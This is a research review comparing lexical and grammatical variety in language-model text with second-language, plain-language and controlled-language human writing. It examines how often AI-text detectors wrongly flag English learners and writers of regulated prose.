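The second-language writers in this study were probably not typical learners. Kendro and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and a quarter of them had doctorates. Participants whose dominant language was not English took a C-test, in which they filled in missing parts of words, but the paper does not report their scores. People who sign up for a study in English and can write 250 words on request are unlikely to be beginners.

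The study is therefore good evidence that writing in a second language does not in itself reduce lexical variety, but it provides little evidence about writers at A2 or B1. The education levels don't indicate English proficiency, because a person can have a doctorate and weak English.

The task may also have made differences between the groups harder to see. The question needed no specialist knowledge, and participants received a flat fee, so they had little reason to spend time looking for a better word. Kendro and colleagues raise both points. The abstract of the journal version, *Do Large Language Models Produce Texts With "Human-Like" Lexical Diversity?* (2026), limits the conclusion about ChatGPT to answers to this essay question.

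Older research gives some reason to expect less variety from weaker learners. *Using the Relative Entropy of Linguistic Complexity to Assess L2 Language Proficiency* reports that writing differed more from A1 writing on lexical measures as proficiency rose, though these measures cover more than variety. Kendro and colleagues cite studies that found less variety in second-language writing, including González (2017) on college writing, Yu (2020) on argumentative essays and Treffers-Daller (2013) on learners of French. But they also cite Nasseri and Thompson (2021), who found no meaningful difference in dissertation abstracts. One plausible explanation is that the difference disappears as second-language writers become proficient.

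Using a model may also close this gap in lexical variety. Lin and colleagues (2025), cited by Kendro and colleagues, report that lexical variety rose markedly in research abstracts by second-language authors once generative AI was available. If ChatGPT caused the increase, a detector that treats low variety as a sign of machine text would tend to flag the authors who had not used it.

### How the comparison group can reverse the result

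In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) reviewed 44 studies and reported that almost all of those measuring lexical variety found less of it in model text than in human text. They name only two exceptions, Zindela (2023) and Zhang and Crosthwaite, but the second is doubtful because Zhang and Crosthwaite describe their students' words as more varied than ChatGPT's.

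Fredrick and Craven (2025), in *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability*, found the opposite when the human writers were students writing in a second language. They compared 50 essays by university students in the United Arab Emirates, mostly speakers of Arabic or Urdu, with 50 by GPT-4 Turbo. The students wrote in class, with 10 minutes to plan and 30 to write. GPT-4 Turbo received the same questions and had to match the students' average length. Its essays had a TTR of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the students, and an MTLD of 118, compared with 67.

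A smaller study, *A stylometric machine learning framework for authorship attribution*, gives a similar result for stories by non-native students of German. The average TTR was 0.58 for 30 student stories and 0.74 for 30 by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's stories were slightly longer, so length does not explain its higher ratio. The students' figure may be too high, though, because their reported averages of 245 different words out of 482 would give about 0.51.

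*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* contrasts Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey with Fredrick and Craven's study and concludes that whether machine text is more or less varied than human text depends on which humans it is compared with. The results for GPT-3.5 support this. Its essays were more varied than those of Kendro and colleagues' paid volunteers, but its edited passages were less varied than the scientists' originals. The tasks also differed, since a model has more freedom when writing an essay than when editing a passage.

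The comparison writers' practice and effort may matter more than their first language. In Kendro and colleagues' study, even first-language writers with doctorates had lower MATTR than every version of ChatGPT. Scientists revise their papers over weeks and have more reason to avoid repetition than someone answering an exam question for a flat fee.

The choice of model also matters. Of the 44 studies in the survey, 25 used GPT-3.5. Kendro and colleagues note that, in earlier comparisons, older ChatGPT models often had less lexical variety than human writing and newer ones often had more. A study comparing an older model with skilled writers therefore differs in two ways from one comparing a newer model with learners, and nobody has measured how much each difference affects the results.

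### Grammatical variety in two generations of models

Two studies of news writing also compare models with professionals, but their results are easy to misread because they mostly measure grammar. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) reuses news text that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues assembled for a 2024 study. The text consists of opening paragraphs from *The New York Times* and imitations by six models from 2023. Each model received the headline and first three words of each article and wrote the rest of the paragraph.

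Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed all the text with a detailed computer grammar of English, which distinguishes lexical entries from lexical types. Entries are roughly the items in a dictionary, so counting them measures vocabulary. A lexical type is a grammatical class of words that combine with other words in the same way. For example, "law" as an ordinary noun and "law" in "there is a law that..." are separate entries with different types.

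The journalists used a larger vocabulary than any single model. Zamaraeva and colleagues say the journalists used roughly twice as many entries, but the published counts support this only for entries unique to one side. In the comparison with the largest model, 5,302 entries appeared only in the journalists' text and 2,745 only in the model's.

Lexical types showed the opposite result. The researchers used the Shannon index, which applies the entropy formula to the share of each class in a text. The index is higher when a text uses more classes and uses them more evenly. Five of the six models scored higher than the journalists. The highest score is equivalent to about 131 equally common classes, compared with about 113 for the journalists.

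In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer, instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, and articles from 2025. The journalists' writing had barely changed, but the newer models used a narrower range of lexical types than both the journalists and the 2023 models. They also used a narrower range of sentence constructions.

This does not mean that the newer models had or used a smaller vocabulary. Part of the change was in punctuation, which the grammar also divides into types, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. Personal pronouns such as "you" and "we" were more typical of the older models. Only 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% for the 2023 models and 32% for the journalists in 2025.

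It is unclear why the newer models were narrower. The 2023 models were base models that continued a piece of text. The newer models were instruction-tuned and were prompted to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences. The tuning, the prompt or some other difference between the generations could be responsible.

Gude and colleagues' results are compatible with those from the exam essays, in which newer models used a wider variety of words than older ones. A writer can use many different nouns, verbs and adjectives while keeping to those few grammatical classes.

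### Similarity between model texts

The best evidence for reduced variety in model output comes from comparing texts with one another. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) ran an early experiment in which 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers, wrote 300 short argumentative essays. They wrote 100 alone, 100 with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and 100 with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

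Padmakumar and He found that different writers' essays became more alike with InstructGPT's help but not significantly so with GPT-3's. The TTR of the pooled essays was similar, at 0.119 for people writing alone and 0.115 with InstructGPT, so a smaller vocabulary does not explain the change. (Both figures are low because each pool contains tens of thousands of words.) The difference was clearer in longer strings. The number of different five-word strings divided by the total was 0.991 for people writing alone and 0.977 with InstructGPT, so the share of repeats rose from 0.9% to 2.3%.

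Later studies found similar effects on content. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. In a randomised trial, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared the meaning of essays that people wrote with and without a model. Essays by heavy users formed one small cluster, while unaided essays were spread widely. Essays by people who only asked the model for advice or information were closer to the unaided ones.

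More recent models also tell similar stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by people with stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, using 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Annotators read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a person and a different model, they chose the different model's story 91% of the time.

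Even when the first story was by a person, annotators chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time. This figure comes from only 11 sets of stories, but automatic comparisons of far more sets showed the same tendency. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that leading models write a kind of average story, which is fairly similar to many human stories even though those human stories differ greatly from each other. Raising the temperature or telling the model what to avoid did little to make the stories more varied.

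*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measured 67 linguistic features in five registers. The models it tested generally varied less from text to text than people did in every register except spoken conversation. In the exam essays, lexical variety differed less among essays by the same version of ChatGPT than among essays by the same human group. The standard deviation of MATTR, a measure of lexical variety, was 0.6 to 0.8 for each version and 1.6 to 2.1 for each human group.

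Whether different models resemble one another depends on what researchers measure. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes an "Artificial Hivemind" reported by Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in which models repeated themselves and, more strikingly, gave answers similar to other models'. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, argue that such results depend too heavily on a single score for overall similarity of meaning. They applied 25 measures to answers from 18 models, with at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 open-ended prompts.

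On the measures' common scale, a score of 1 means that answers from two models differ no more than several answers from one model do. A score of 0 means they differ as much as random answers to any of the prompts. The models scored 0.91 for overall meaning but only 0.34 for shared wording and 0.33 for MTLD, so they tended to say similar things in different words.

Qiu and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, most of the measures that changed showed each model becoming more consistent with itself and less like the others. They compared models only with one another, so their results don't show how varied people's answers would have been. But the results fit an earlier finding by Zamaraeva and colleagues that a sample drawn from all six models' news text had a more varied vocabulary than the journalists' text, although each model's text alone had a less varied one.

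### Whether models and learners share reduced variety

Weaker learners probably repeat words more within an essay than first-language writers do. Recent models writing similar essays repeat words less, so low variety within a single text is not a trait the two groups share. Prose written by older models or edited by models can be more repetitive than skilled professional writing, but a teacher compares students with each other.

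A single model's outputs are more alike than texts by different people, mainly in their content and longer strings of words. None of these studies tests whether second-language writers' texts are also unusually alike. As a first test, researchers could cut Kendro and colleagues' essays to the same length, pool the 30 from each group and compare the pooled TTRs. If the second-language pools were as varied as the first-language ones, sameness across texts would be another trait that second-language writing does not share with machine text, at least among proficient writers.

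A detector usually receives one essay and cannot measure how similar it is to essays it has not seen. But a trained classifier may have learned what many model-written essays have in common, including the arguments and examples that models tend to produce for a familiar question. A student who used the same arguments and examples could then be flagged despite having an ordinary vocabulary, whether or not they were writing in their first language.

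## Plain language and other writing done to rules

Some writers repeat words because a rule requires it. A maintenance manual that calls a part a "valve" has to use that word on every page, and an official writing a leaflet may have to choose "help" over "assistance". A detector that looks for common words and repetition could flag these writers' work, however good their English is. But the rules vary widely, and some hardly restrict vocabulary at all.

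### Four kinds of simplified writing

Officials, lawyers and companies use plain language to write for the general public. ISO's *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1), published in 2023, defines it as writing in which the intended readers can easily find, understand and use the information. The standard advises authors to choose familiar words and write clear, concise sentences, but it puts readers' success above readability formulas.

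Word choice is a small part of plain language. According to *ISO plain language standard*, a page by the International Plain Language Federation, which initiated the project, only about 34 of the standard's roughly 485 ideas (7%) focus on word choice. Many of the others concern structure or testing a document with readers, so two documents can both follow the standard and have quite different vocabularies. Some institutions add their own limits. For example, *Plain language*, from the Publications Office of the European Union, allows no more than five sentences in a paragraph and three levels of headings.

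ISO distinguishes plain language from easy language, which is for people who have difficulty understanding what they read because of a health condition or a lack of fluency in the language. Easy Read is a kind of easy language for people with intellectual disabilities. Under the European rules in Inclusion Europe's *Information for all* (2010), writers use words their readers know well, explain difficult ones and keep the same word for the same thing throughout. Inclusion Europe also wants people with intellectual disabilities to help choose the content and check the text. The Publications Office of the European Union adds rules on appearance, such as pictures to the left of the text, 14-point Arial or Tahoma and a maximum of 20 pages. Much of this formatting is lost when someone pastes the text into a detector.

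Controlled technical languages have the strictest rules on vocabulary. ASD, the European aerospace and defence industry association, publishes ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English (STE) for authors of technical manuals. It has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each with one meaning and one part of speech. The dictionary also lists about 1,200 words that authors may not use and suggests alternatives. Authors can add the technical nouns and verbs of their own field. These restrictions are especially useful to technicians who read English as a second language, as tcworld's *ASD-STE100 Issue 9* points out.

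Graded texts are for people still learning to read a language. Publishers of graded storybooks set a word list for each level, typically a few hundred words at the lowest and a few thousand at the highest. Volunteers write Simple English Wikipedia for children and for adults learning English. Its guidelines recommend basic vocabulary and short sentences, but nobody checks every article against a fixed list, so two articles may differ far more in difficulty than two storybooks at the same level.

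### One sentence in official and plain English

The foreword to ISO's plain-language standard contains a legal notice that is not very plain:

> ISO shall not be held responsible for identifying any or all such patent rights.

A plain version might read:

> ISO is not responsible for finding patents. You must check for patents yourself.

The official sentence has 14 words and repeats none of them, so its type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) is 1. The plain version has 13 words but only 11 different ones, because "for" and "patents" each occur twice, so its ratio is 0.85. The table shows how each rule should affect the three signals, all else being equal.

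| Rule | In the example | Perplexity | Formulaic phrasing | Lexical variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use common words | "finding" for "identifying" | Lower | More frequent word pairs, fewer rare ones | Little direct effect |
| Use one term for each thing | "patents" both times | Lower after the first mention | More repeated strings | Lower |
| Keep sentences short | Sentences of 7 and 6 words instead of 14 | Could rise or fall | Fewer long linking phrases | Little direct effect |
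| Repeat the layout | The same headings in every notice | Lower once the pattern is familiar | More repeated strings | Lower across documents |

Using one term for each thing probably has the clearest effect. Suppose a model gives "patents" a probability of 0.02 at its first occurrence and 0.3 at its second (invented figures). The word's surprisal falls from 5.6 bits to 1.7, and switching to a synonym would lose most of that drop. ISO's foreword switches terms, calling the people who apply the standard both "implementers" and "users", while the plain version calls them "you".

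The effect of short sentences on predictability is harder to assess. The first word of a sentence tends to be less predictable than a word in the middle, and a text with shorter sentences has more first words, but a short sentence also has less room for an unusual construction. Repeated layout should make text more predictable, which is partly the intention. One of ISO's guidelines is to "use headings to help readers predict what comes next", and such headings will probably help a language model do the same.

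In this case, however, the official sentence may well have the lower perplexity. ISO prints it in one foreword after another, so a model trained on many copies of it could predict almost every word. The plain version uses more common words, but in a new combination. Something similar could happen whenever a writer replaces a stock legal clause with fresh wording.

A controlled language can also make wording less predictable. In STE, the verb "follow" means only "come after", so writers must use "Obey the safety instructions", according to TechScribe's *ASD Simplified Technical English*. Most people would write "Follow", and a model trained on ordinary English would give that word a higher probability. The plain version of the patent notice would also break STE's rules. Writers can use "make sure" but not "check", "verify", "confirm" or "ensure", according to TechScribe's *ASD-STE100 Simplified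 Technical English*.

### The theory of constrained communication

Linguists who study translation and second-language writing have proposed a more general reason why such texts might look alike. In 2012, Lanstyák and Heltai argued that physical, cognitive and social factors limit all communication, and suggested calling communication "constrained" when one or more of these factors play a greater part than usual. *The complex case of constrained communication* (Ivaska, Bernardini and Ferraresi, 2024) reviews the research that followed.

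Translators and second-language writers have two languages active in their minds, and keeping them apart takes effort. They may also take more care to follow the norms of the standard language. This effort and care should lead them to choose safer words, use fewer idioms and link ideas more explicitly.

*On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts* (Rabinovich, Nisioi and colleagues, 2016) tested this on European Parliament debates. It compared English speeches by members from England, English speeches by members from outside the UK and Ireland, and English translations of speeches in other languages. Native English speakers made the translations, so only the non-native members were using a second language.

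A classifier sorted samples of about 2,000 words into native speeches, non-native speeches and translations with 96.6% accuracy, using only the frequencies of words like "the" and "which". Non-native speeches and translations are therefore different kinds of English. But when the researchers had software divide the samples into only two clusters, it grouped the non-native speeches with the translations and put the native speeches in the other cluster.

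Non-native and translated parliamentary speeches had a narrower range of words, fewer idioms and pronouns, and more phrases linking one sentence to the next than native speeches. They contained "in addition" twice as often, "moreover" four times as often and "to conclude" almost six times as often. ChatGPT also often used "moreover" and "in addition" when writing student essays. This suggests that models and fluent second-language speakers overuse some of the same phrases, although the comparison is indirect because parliamentary speeches are very different from student essays.

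The accuracy figures are weak evidence about individual speakers because Rabinovich and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each group before cutting them into samples, so every sample mixed many people's words. Their vocabulary measure used about 780,000 words from each group, so it captured variety across many speeches, not repetition within one. A non-native member may have repeated words no more than a colleague from England.

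Some of the similarity also came from particular languages. The researchers trained one simple language model on the sequences of word classes in translations from Romance languages, such as French and Italian, and another on translations from Germanic languages. The Romance model was better at predicting English speeches by Romance speakers, with a perplexity of 8.43 compared with 8.64 for the Germanic model (lower is better). The Germanic model was better for Germanic speakers, but only slightly (8.77 compared with 8.79). Constraint in general can't explain a pattern that depends on which other language the speaker or translator was using.

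Kruger and Van Rooy (2016), in *Constrained language*, found further similarities between translated English and an established non-native variety of English. Both were more formal than native English and spelled out more information, and both had features that the researchers attribute to mental strain. Translators added detail in compressed phrases, while the non-native writers relied more on clauses. Kruger, who now publishes as Haidee Kotze, and Van Rooy later edited a volume on this research. Its introduction, *The constrained communication framework for studying contact-influenced varieties* (2024), sets out five dimensions along which communication can be constrained.

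Newspaper editorials show a similar drop in variety. *Cognitive constraints in bilingual processing* (Tang, Huang and Cheung, 2025) uses entropy to measure word variety in the first 500 words of 420 editorials from each of *The Guardian*, *China Daily* and the *Global Times*. Chinese journalists write the *China Daily* editorials in English, and those in the *Global Times* are translations from Chinese. *The Guardian* averaged 0.25 bits more than *China Daily* and 0.28 bits more than the *Global Times*. A difference of 0.25 bits is like having about 19% more equally common words to choose from.

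Tang and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as a sign of mental effort, but they did not measure effort. Each group of texts came from a different newspaper, with its own subjects, politics and house style. A strict style guide could also lower entropy, as could writing in a second language. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare first- and second-language writers at the same newspaper.

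The case for universal marks of constraint weakens as studies cover more languages and registers. Ivaska and colleagues compared native, second-language and translated texts in English, Finnish and Italian, using two registers for each language. They counted pairs of grammatically linked word classes, such as a noun and its adjective, and found no effect that held across all the languages and registers. Second-language English relied more on verbs and less on nouns than native English, but second-language Finnish favoured nouns. Even among the pairs the researchers selected for distinguishing constrained from native texts, the main pattern was a difference between registers.

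### Extending the theory to rules and to models

The theory was built around people handling two languages, but a writer following a style guide may be using only one. Different constraints can also affect word choice differently, since a written rule can impose a phrase that people working in a second language tend to avoid. Simplified Technical English (STE) requires "make sure" in place of four common alternatives, but the phrase appeared half as often in non-native parliamentary speeches as in native ones, and only a fifth as often in the translations.

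A language model is harder to fit into the theory, because it has none of the limits that the theory relies on. It doesn't have to suppress a French word to find an English one, and it has no exam time limit or fear of making a mistake. Its training and prompt make some outputs much more likely than others, so one could call its writing constrained in a loose sense. But Lanstyák and Heltai started from the premise that all communication is constrained to some degree. If every influence on a text counts as a constraint, the theory no longer predicts which texts should be alike.

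The parallel between translators and models is closer. Rabinovich and colleagues cite the linguist Sandra Halverson's claim that translators use more prototypical language, and Mikros describes models in their default mode as tending towards "average" patterns. A translator may choose the typical word out of caution or fatigue, while a model tends to produce it because training made it likely. The results can be similar, but that does not mean Halverson's theory explains both.

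The specific marks of model writing only partly fit the theory. Models' heavy use of "moreover" matches the non-native speeches, and their formal vocabulary matches the tendency Kruger and Van Rooy found. But newer ChatGPT models used a wider variety of words in exam essays than people did, whereas the theory predicts less variety. Models also tend to use many nouns, while second-language English tends to rely more on verbs.

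### The same models under different instructions

A researcher can isolate the effect of writing rules by changing the rules and keeping the author the same. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, by the independent researcher Stanislav Kirichenko, does this with Russian text from four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote twice on each of 45 tasks under each of three briefs: a neutral one, a strict editorial one and one to avoid typical features of machine writing. This produced 1,079 texts. Kirichenko had reviewed 73 earlier studies and found none that varied the writing conditions while holding the origin of the text fixed.

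Each text was then scored on four measures of how machine-like it was: an index of countable style and format features with weights fixed in advance, a classifier trained on the same features, average surprisal under a Russian language model, and another model's judgment. The table shows the average change in each score from the neutral brief. The measures use different scales, so only the direction of change can be compared across them.

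| Measure | Strict editorial brief | Brief to avoid machine-like features |
|---|---|---|
| Style index (0–100) | More machine-like (+3.28) | Less machine-like (−1.77) |
| Trained classifier (0–1) | More machine-like (+0.05) | Less machine-like (−0.09) |
| Average surprisal (higher means less machine-like) | No clear change (+0.01) | Less machine-like (+0.11) |
| Judge model (0–100) | No significant change (+0.51) | More machine-like (+0.52) |

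All four measures shifted when the brief included an instruction to avoid machine-like features, but the judge's scores moved in the opposite direction from the other three. Kirichenko concludes that "machine-likeness" is not a single property that every detector measures. That may be true, but the disagreement depends on the least reliable of the four measures. The judge gave 86% of texts one of two scores, and its repeated scores for the same text often differed by more than the effect in the table. Kirichenko also wrote the detailed plans for the classifier, the surprisal measure and the judge after seeing the index's results.

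The strict editorial brief is closer to plain-language rules, so its results are more relevant here. It made the texts score as more machine-like on both the index and the classifier, but it didn't make them measurably more predictable. Writing rules may therefore affect a detector's score even if they don't change perplexity.

Formatting accounts for the index's rise. When Kirichenko removed the features that count formatting such as headings and lists, the 3.28-point increase became a 1.69-point decrease, although the decrease was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The classifier's score still rose without those features, so formatting can't be the whole explanation. The classifier results cover only one of the three genres, web pages written to rank well in search engines.

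Removing the markers for bold type from one text, without changing its wording, lowered a classifier's estimate that a machine had written it from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23. The software had treated the bold lines as headings, and without the markers it counted some of them as ordinary prose. Plain language and Easy Read both depend on headings and clear layout, so how a detector handles these could matter as much as the writer's vocabulary.

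However, models wrote all the texts in this experiment. It shows that instructions can change the score of machine text, but we can only infer that a style guide would change the score of human text in the same way.

### Detector results on regulated human writing

Kirichenko also tested the classifier on 803 human texts from before 2022, after grading most of their sources by how strictly they regulate writing. The table gives the median and highest false positive rates across several tests, each of which held back different material from training.

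| Human texts | Regulation (0 = freest, 3 = strictest) | Median false positive rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form prose | 0 | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| News and journalism | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| Template-based web pages | 2 | 2.6% | 37.7% |
| Scientific prose | 3 | 6.6% | 52.1% |
| Translations | Not graded | 3.4% | 12.3% |

The median flag rate for all human texts together was 3.8%. Scientific prose was above that median, which fits the idea that regulated writing looks machine-like. But free-form prose was almost level with scientific prose, and template-based pages were below both. Translations were not flagged unusually often, although the theory of constraint might lead us to expect it. These comparisons are rough because free-form prose was in only two of the tests and template-based pages in four, while the other categories were in all 18. Each category was also a single genre, so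 the effect of regulation can't be separated from that of subject or source.

The highest rates are more worrying. The classifier never trained on human news, science or translations. In one test, Kirichenko also withheld the template-based web pages, so the only human writing it could learn from was free-form prose. It then flagged 31% of all the human texts in that test as machine-written, and 52% of the scientific ones. This is probably because a classifier whose only examples of regulated writing come from machines learns to treat regulation itself as a sign of machine writing.

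Other detectors' results differ just as widely on formal human prose. In the Czech tests, the word-based classifier flagged most thesis abstracts and Plagramme flagged very few. Binoculars wrongly flagged the US Constitution, the only legal text in any of these tests, but the Constitution is so famous that this result is weak evidence of how detectors would treat an ordinary contract.

None of these studies tested a detector on plain-language leaflets, Easy Read booklets, STE manuals or graded readers by human writers. In the Stanford team's experiment, the closest to such a test, detectors flagged school essays far more often after simplification, but ChatGPT did the simplifying. The claim that detectors wrongly flag people who write in simplified registers therefore rests mostly on inference from how detectors work. Public bodies rewrote many leaflets in plain language long before ChatGPT,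 so running detectors on those leaflets and their originals would be an easy way to test this claim.

### Dense machine prose and plain human prose

Plain language could also draw fewer false flags, because the default prose of instruction-tuned models is often dense and full of nouns. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) examines this pattern, and the title of *Dense and Disconnected*, a study of ChatGPT's academic writing, reflects it. A model asked for the patent notice without further instructions might well write "Identification of applicable patent rights remains the responsibility of the implementing organisation" (an invented example). That sentence turns "identify" and "responsible" into nouns. Plain-language guides commonly tell writers to use verbs instead, as in "You must check for patents yourself".

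STE is even stricter. According to ASD's *Tools for STE*, software that checks a manual should be able to find the passive voice and sentences or strings of nouns that are too long. An author who followed these rules would avoid several habits that readers now associate with ChatGPT.

The two families of detector could therefore disagree about a plain leaflet. A likelihood-based detector might flag it for its common, repeated words, while a classifier trained on models' default prose might pass it because it lacks the long words and noun phrases the classifier learned to associate with machines. Including the leaflet's headings and lists in the input could change the classifier's result.

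This contrast applies to a model's default style, and a user can ask for a different one. If a council officer and a chatbot follow the same plain-language guide, both will aim for short sentences, familiar words and headings. Their leaflets are likely to be much harder to tell apart than an officer's leaflet and a typical ChatGPT essay, but none of these studies has made that comparison.

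## How often detectors flag second-language writers

Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged TOEFL essays 56 percentage points more often than essays by American eighth-graders, but their study used only 179 essays. Researchers have since run detectors on thousands of essays, and most of these larger audits found a much smaller gap. In one, most detectors did worst on essays by native speakers. The results depend on whose essays the researchers collected, where they set the detection threshold and which writers they used for comparison.

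### 41,743 essays from American schools

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18). English learners wrote 10,664 of the essays. This comparison is fairer than Stanford's because the learners and the other students all attended American schools and wrote the same kind of essay. But one of the three collections that supplied the essays contains only learners' work, and the analysis does not control for the essay question, so part of any gap could come from the topics.

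All 16 detectors are publicly available, and several are versions of the same software trained on different texts. They include none of the large commercial services. For each detector, the researchers looked for the threshold at which the share of human essays it flags equals the share of machine essays it misses. A weak detector flags a great many human essays at that setting, so a teacher worried about false accusations would want a much stricter threshold.

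The table shows the five detectors that best separated human from machine essays, followed by the three with the largest gaps. "Correct rankings" is the share of random pairs, each with one human and one machine-written essay, in which the detector rated the machine-written essay as more machine-like. Guessing would score 50%. The false positive rates are estimates based on the paper's accuracy figures.

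| Detector | Correct rankings | Approximate false positive rate | Extra flags for learners (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 99.4% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Glimpse | 94.8% | 10% | 4.7 |
| Binoculars | 90.7% | 12% | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo version) | 82.9% | 21% | 1.9 |
| BiScope (essay version) | 80.5% | 14% | 1.6 |
| Ghostbuster | 66.7% | 34% | 14.3 |
| DeTeCtive (version trained on the MAGE dataset) | 47.7% | 14% | 18.0 |
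| ZipPy | 26.2% | 58% | 13.5 |

The other eight detectors ranged from 3.5 points more flags for learners to 2.2 points fewer. Altogether, twelve of the 16 flagged learners more often and four flagged them less often, with a median gap of 1.3 points. (The paper calls the gap a difference in mean score, which appears to mean the share of essays flagged.)

The three large gaps come from detectors that hardly work on these essays. Two of them did worse than chance at telling human from machine writing, and Ghostbuster did only somewhat better. The five most accurate detectors all flagged learners more often, but by less than five points.

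### Why a significant gap can be small

Stowe and colleagues also wanted to know whether learner status still mattered after accounting for other differences between the students. They used logistic regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × learner + b₂ × perplexity + b₃ × length + …

Here p is the probability that the detector wrongly flags the essay, and "learner" is 1 for an English learner and 0 for anyone else. The remaining terms cover gender, race and economic status. If b₁ is above zero, a learner is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a non-learner of the same gender, race and economic status whose essay has the same length and perplexity. b₁ was significantly above zero for ten detectors and significantly below zero for two.

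"Significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and with this many essays even a slight difference is significant. If a detector flagged 5% of the other students' essays and 6% of the learners', the difference would meet the paper's strict standard. In a study the size of Stanford's, a one-point gap would be less than one essay.

The coefficient also measures a relative change in the odds, p / (1 − p), which can sound more alarming than the change in the number of flags. Desklib's coefficient of 0.27 multiplies the odds by about 1.3, which would raise a flag rate of 2% to about 2.6%. Ghostbuster's coefficient of 0.95 multiplies the odds by about 2.6, which would raise a rate of 30% to about 52%.

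To judge importance separately, the researchers calculated how much of the regression's predictive power came from each attribute and treated 5% or more as meaningful. Only four detectors had both a significant coefficient against learners and a share that large: Ghostbuster, ZipPy, the essay version of BiScope and the MAGE version of DeTeCtive. For DeTeCtive, the share was 79% of what the regression could predict, not 79% of all the detector's false flags.

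A coefficient can even have the opposite sign from the plain gap. RADAR flagged learners 0.6 percentage points less often than other students, yet its coefficient for learner status was significantly above zero. Learners' essays must have differed in some other way that made RADAR less likely to flag them, and that difference outweighed the effect of learner status. The plain gap matters more to a student facing an accusation, because nobody adjusts a detector's result for the essay's length or perplexity.

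The regression is still useful for explaining the flags. Learner status continued to predict errors for ten detectors after the researchers controlled for perplexity, so low perplexity cannot be the whole reason why these detectors treat learners differently. (They measured it with a single small model, which may not match the perplexity that each detector responds to.)

### Non-White learners and human readers

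The gap varies among learners. When Stowe and colleagues compared smaller groups with everyone else in the data, they found significant differences for non-White learners with seven detectors, but for White learners with only one. In their results table, six of the seven flagged non-White learners more often than other students, while Binoculars flagged some non-White learners less often.

This contrast also looks sharper than it is because there were 9,443 non-White learners and only 1,221 White ones, which made a gap of the same size much harder to detect among White learners. In a more direct comparison, the MAGE version of DeTeCtive flagged non-White male learners 15 to 16 points more often than the rest of the students, and economically disadvantaged White male learners 10 points more often.

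"Non-White" also combines groups with opposite results. Most detectors flagged Asian and Pacific Islander students more often than other students, and Black students less often. First language may explain some of this, but the analysis has no data on students' first languages.

The researchers then asked three expert annotators to distinguish human essays from continuations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The annotators were right 45%, 49% and 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. None showed a significant bias against any group, but each judged only 231 to 318 texts. One labelled non-learners' essays as machine-written 13 percentage points more often than learners' essays, and even that difference was not significant. Samples this small would therefore miss the gaps of one or two points that many of the detectors showed.

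### Asian learners from A2 to B2

The American data do not show how advanced each learner was. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) used essays by 2,496 Asian learners, with recorded CEFR levels from A2 to B2, and 73 native speakers. All of them wrote about banning smoking in restaurants and the importance of part-time jobs. Twelve language models wrote matching essays, with instructions to imitate a person of a given level and background.

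Li and Wan set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of all the human essays. They then measured accuracy on human and machine essays together. Low accuracy at A2 could therefore mean that a detector flagged A2 writers, that it missed machine imitations of A2 writing, or both. The accuracy figures in the table are adjusted for the writers' other characteristics.

| Detector | A2 | B2 | Native | Least accurate for |
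|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.8% | 95.1% | 89.8% | Native speakers |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 89.6% | 91.4% | 87.5% | Native speakers |
| DetectGPT | 79.4% | 82.9% | 77.2% | Native speakers |
| GLTR | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.8% | Native speakers |
| RADAR | 68.9% | 70.2% | 66.9% | Native speakers |
| GPT-2 classifier, base | 64.9% | 56.2% | 54.8% | Native speakers |
| GPT-2 classifier, large | 54.0% | 54.6% | 51.6% | Native speakers |
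| ChatGPT classifier | 74.8% | 70.5% | 74.1% | B2 |
| LLMDet | 50.6% | 45.8% | 50.4% | B2 |
| FastDetectLLM | 48.7% | 48.3% | 49.8% | Upper B1 |

Seven of the ten detectors were least accurate on native speakers' writing. Of the three exceptions, LLMDet and FastDetectLLM were right only about half the time, so their figures mean little. Among learners, accuracy fell steadily from A2 to B2 for GLTR, LLMDet, the base GPT-2 classifier and the ChatGPT classifier, but rose for DetectGPT.

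The paper does not give false positive rates by level, but its other figures make it possible to estimate some. Li and Wan report accuracy separately for each of the twelve models, using equal numbers of human and machine essays:

accuracy = ((1 − false positive rate) + detection rate) / 2

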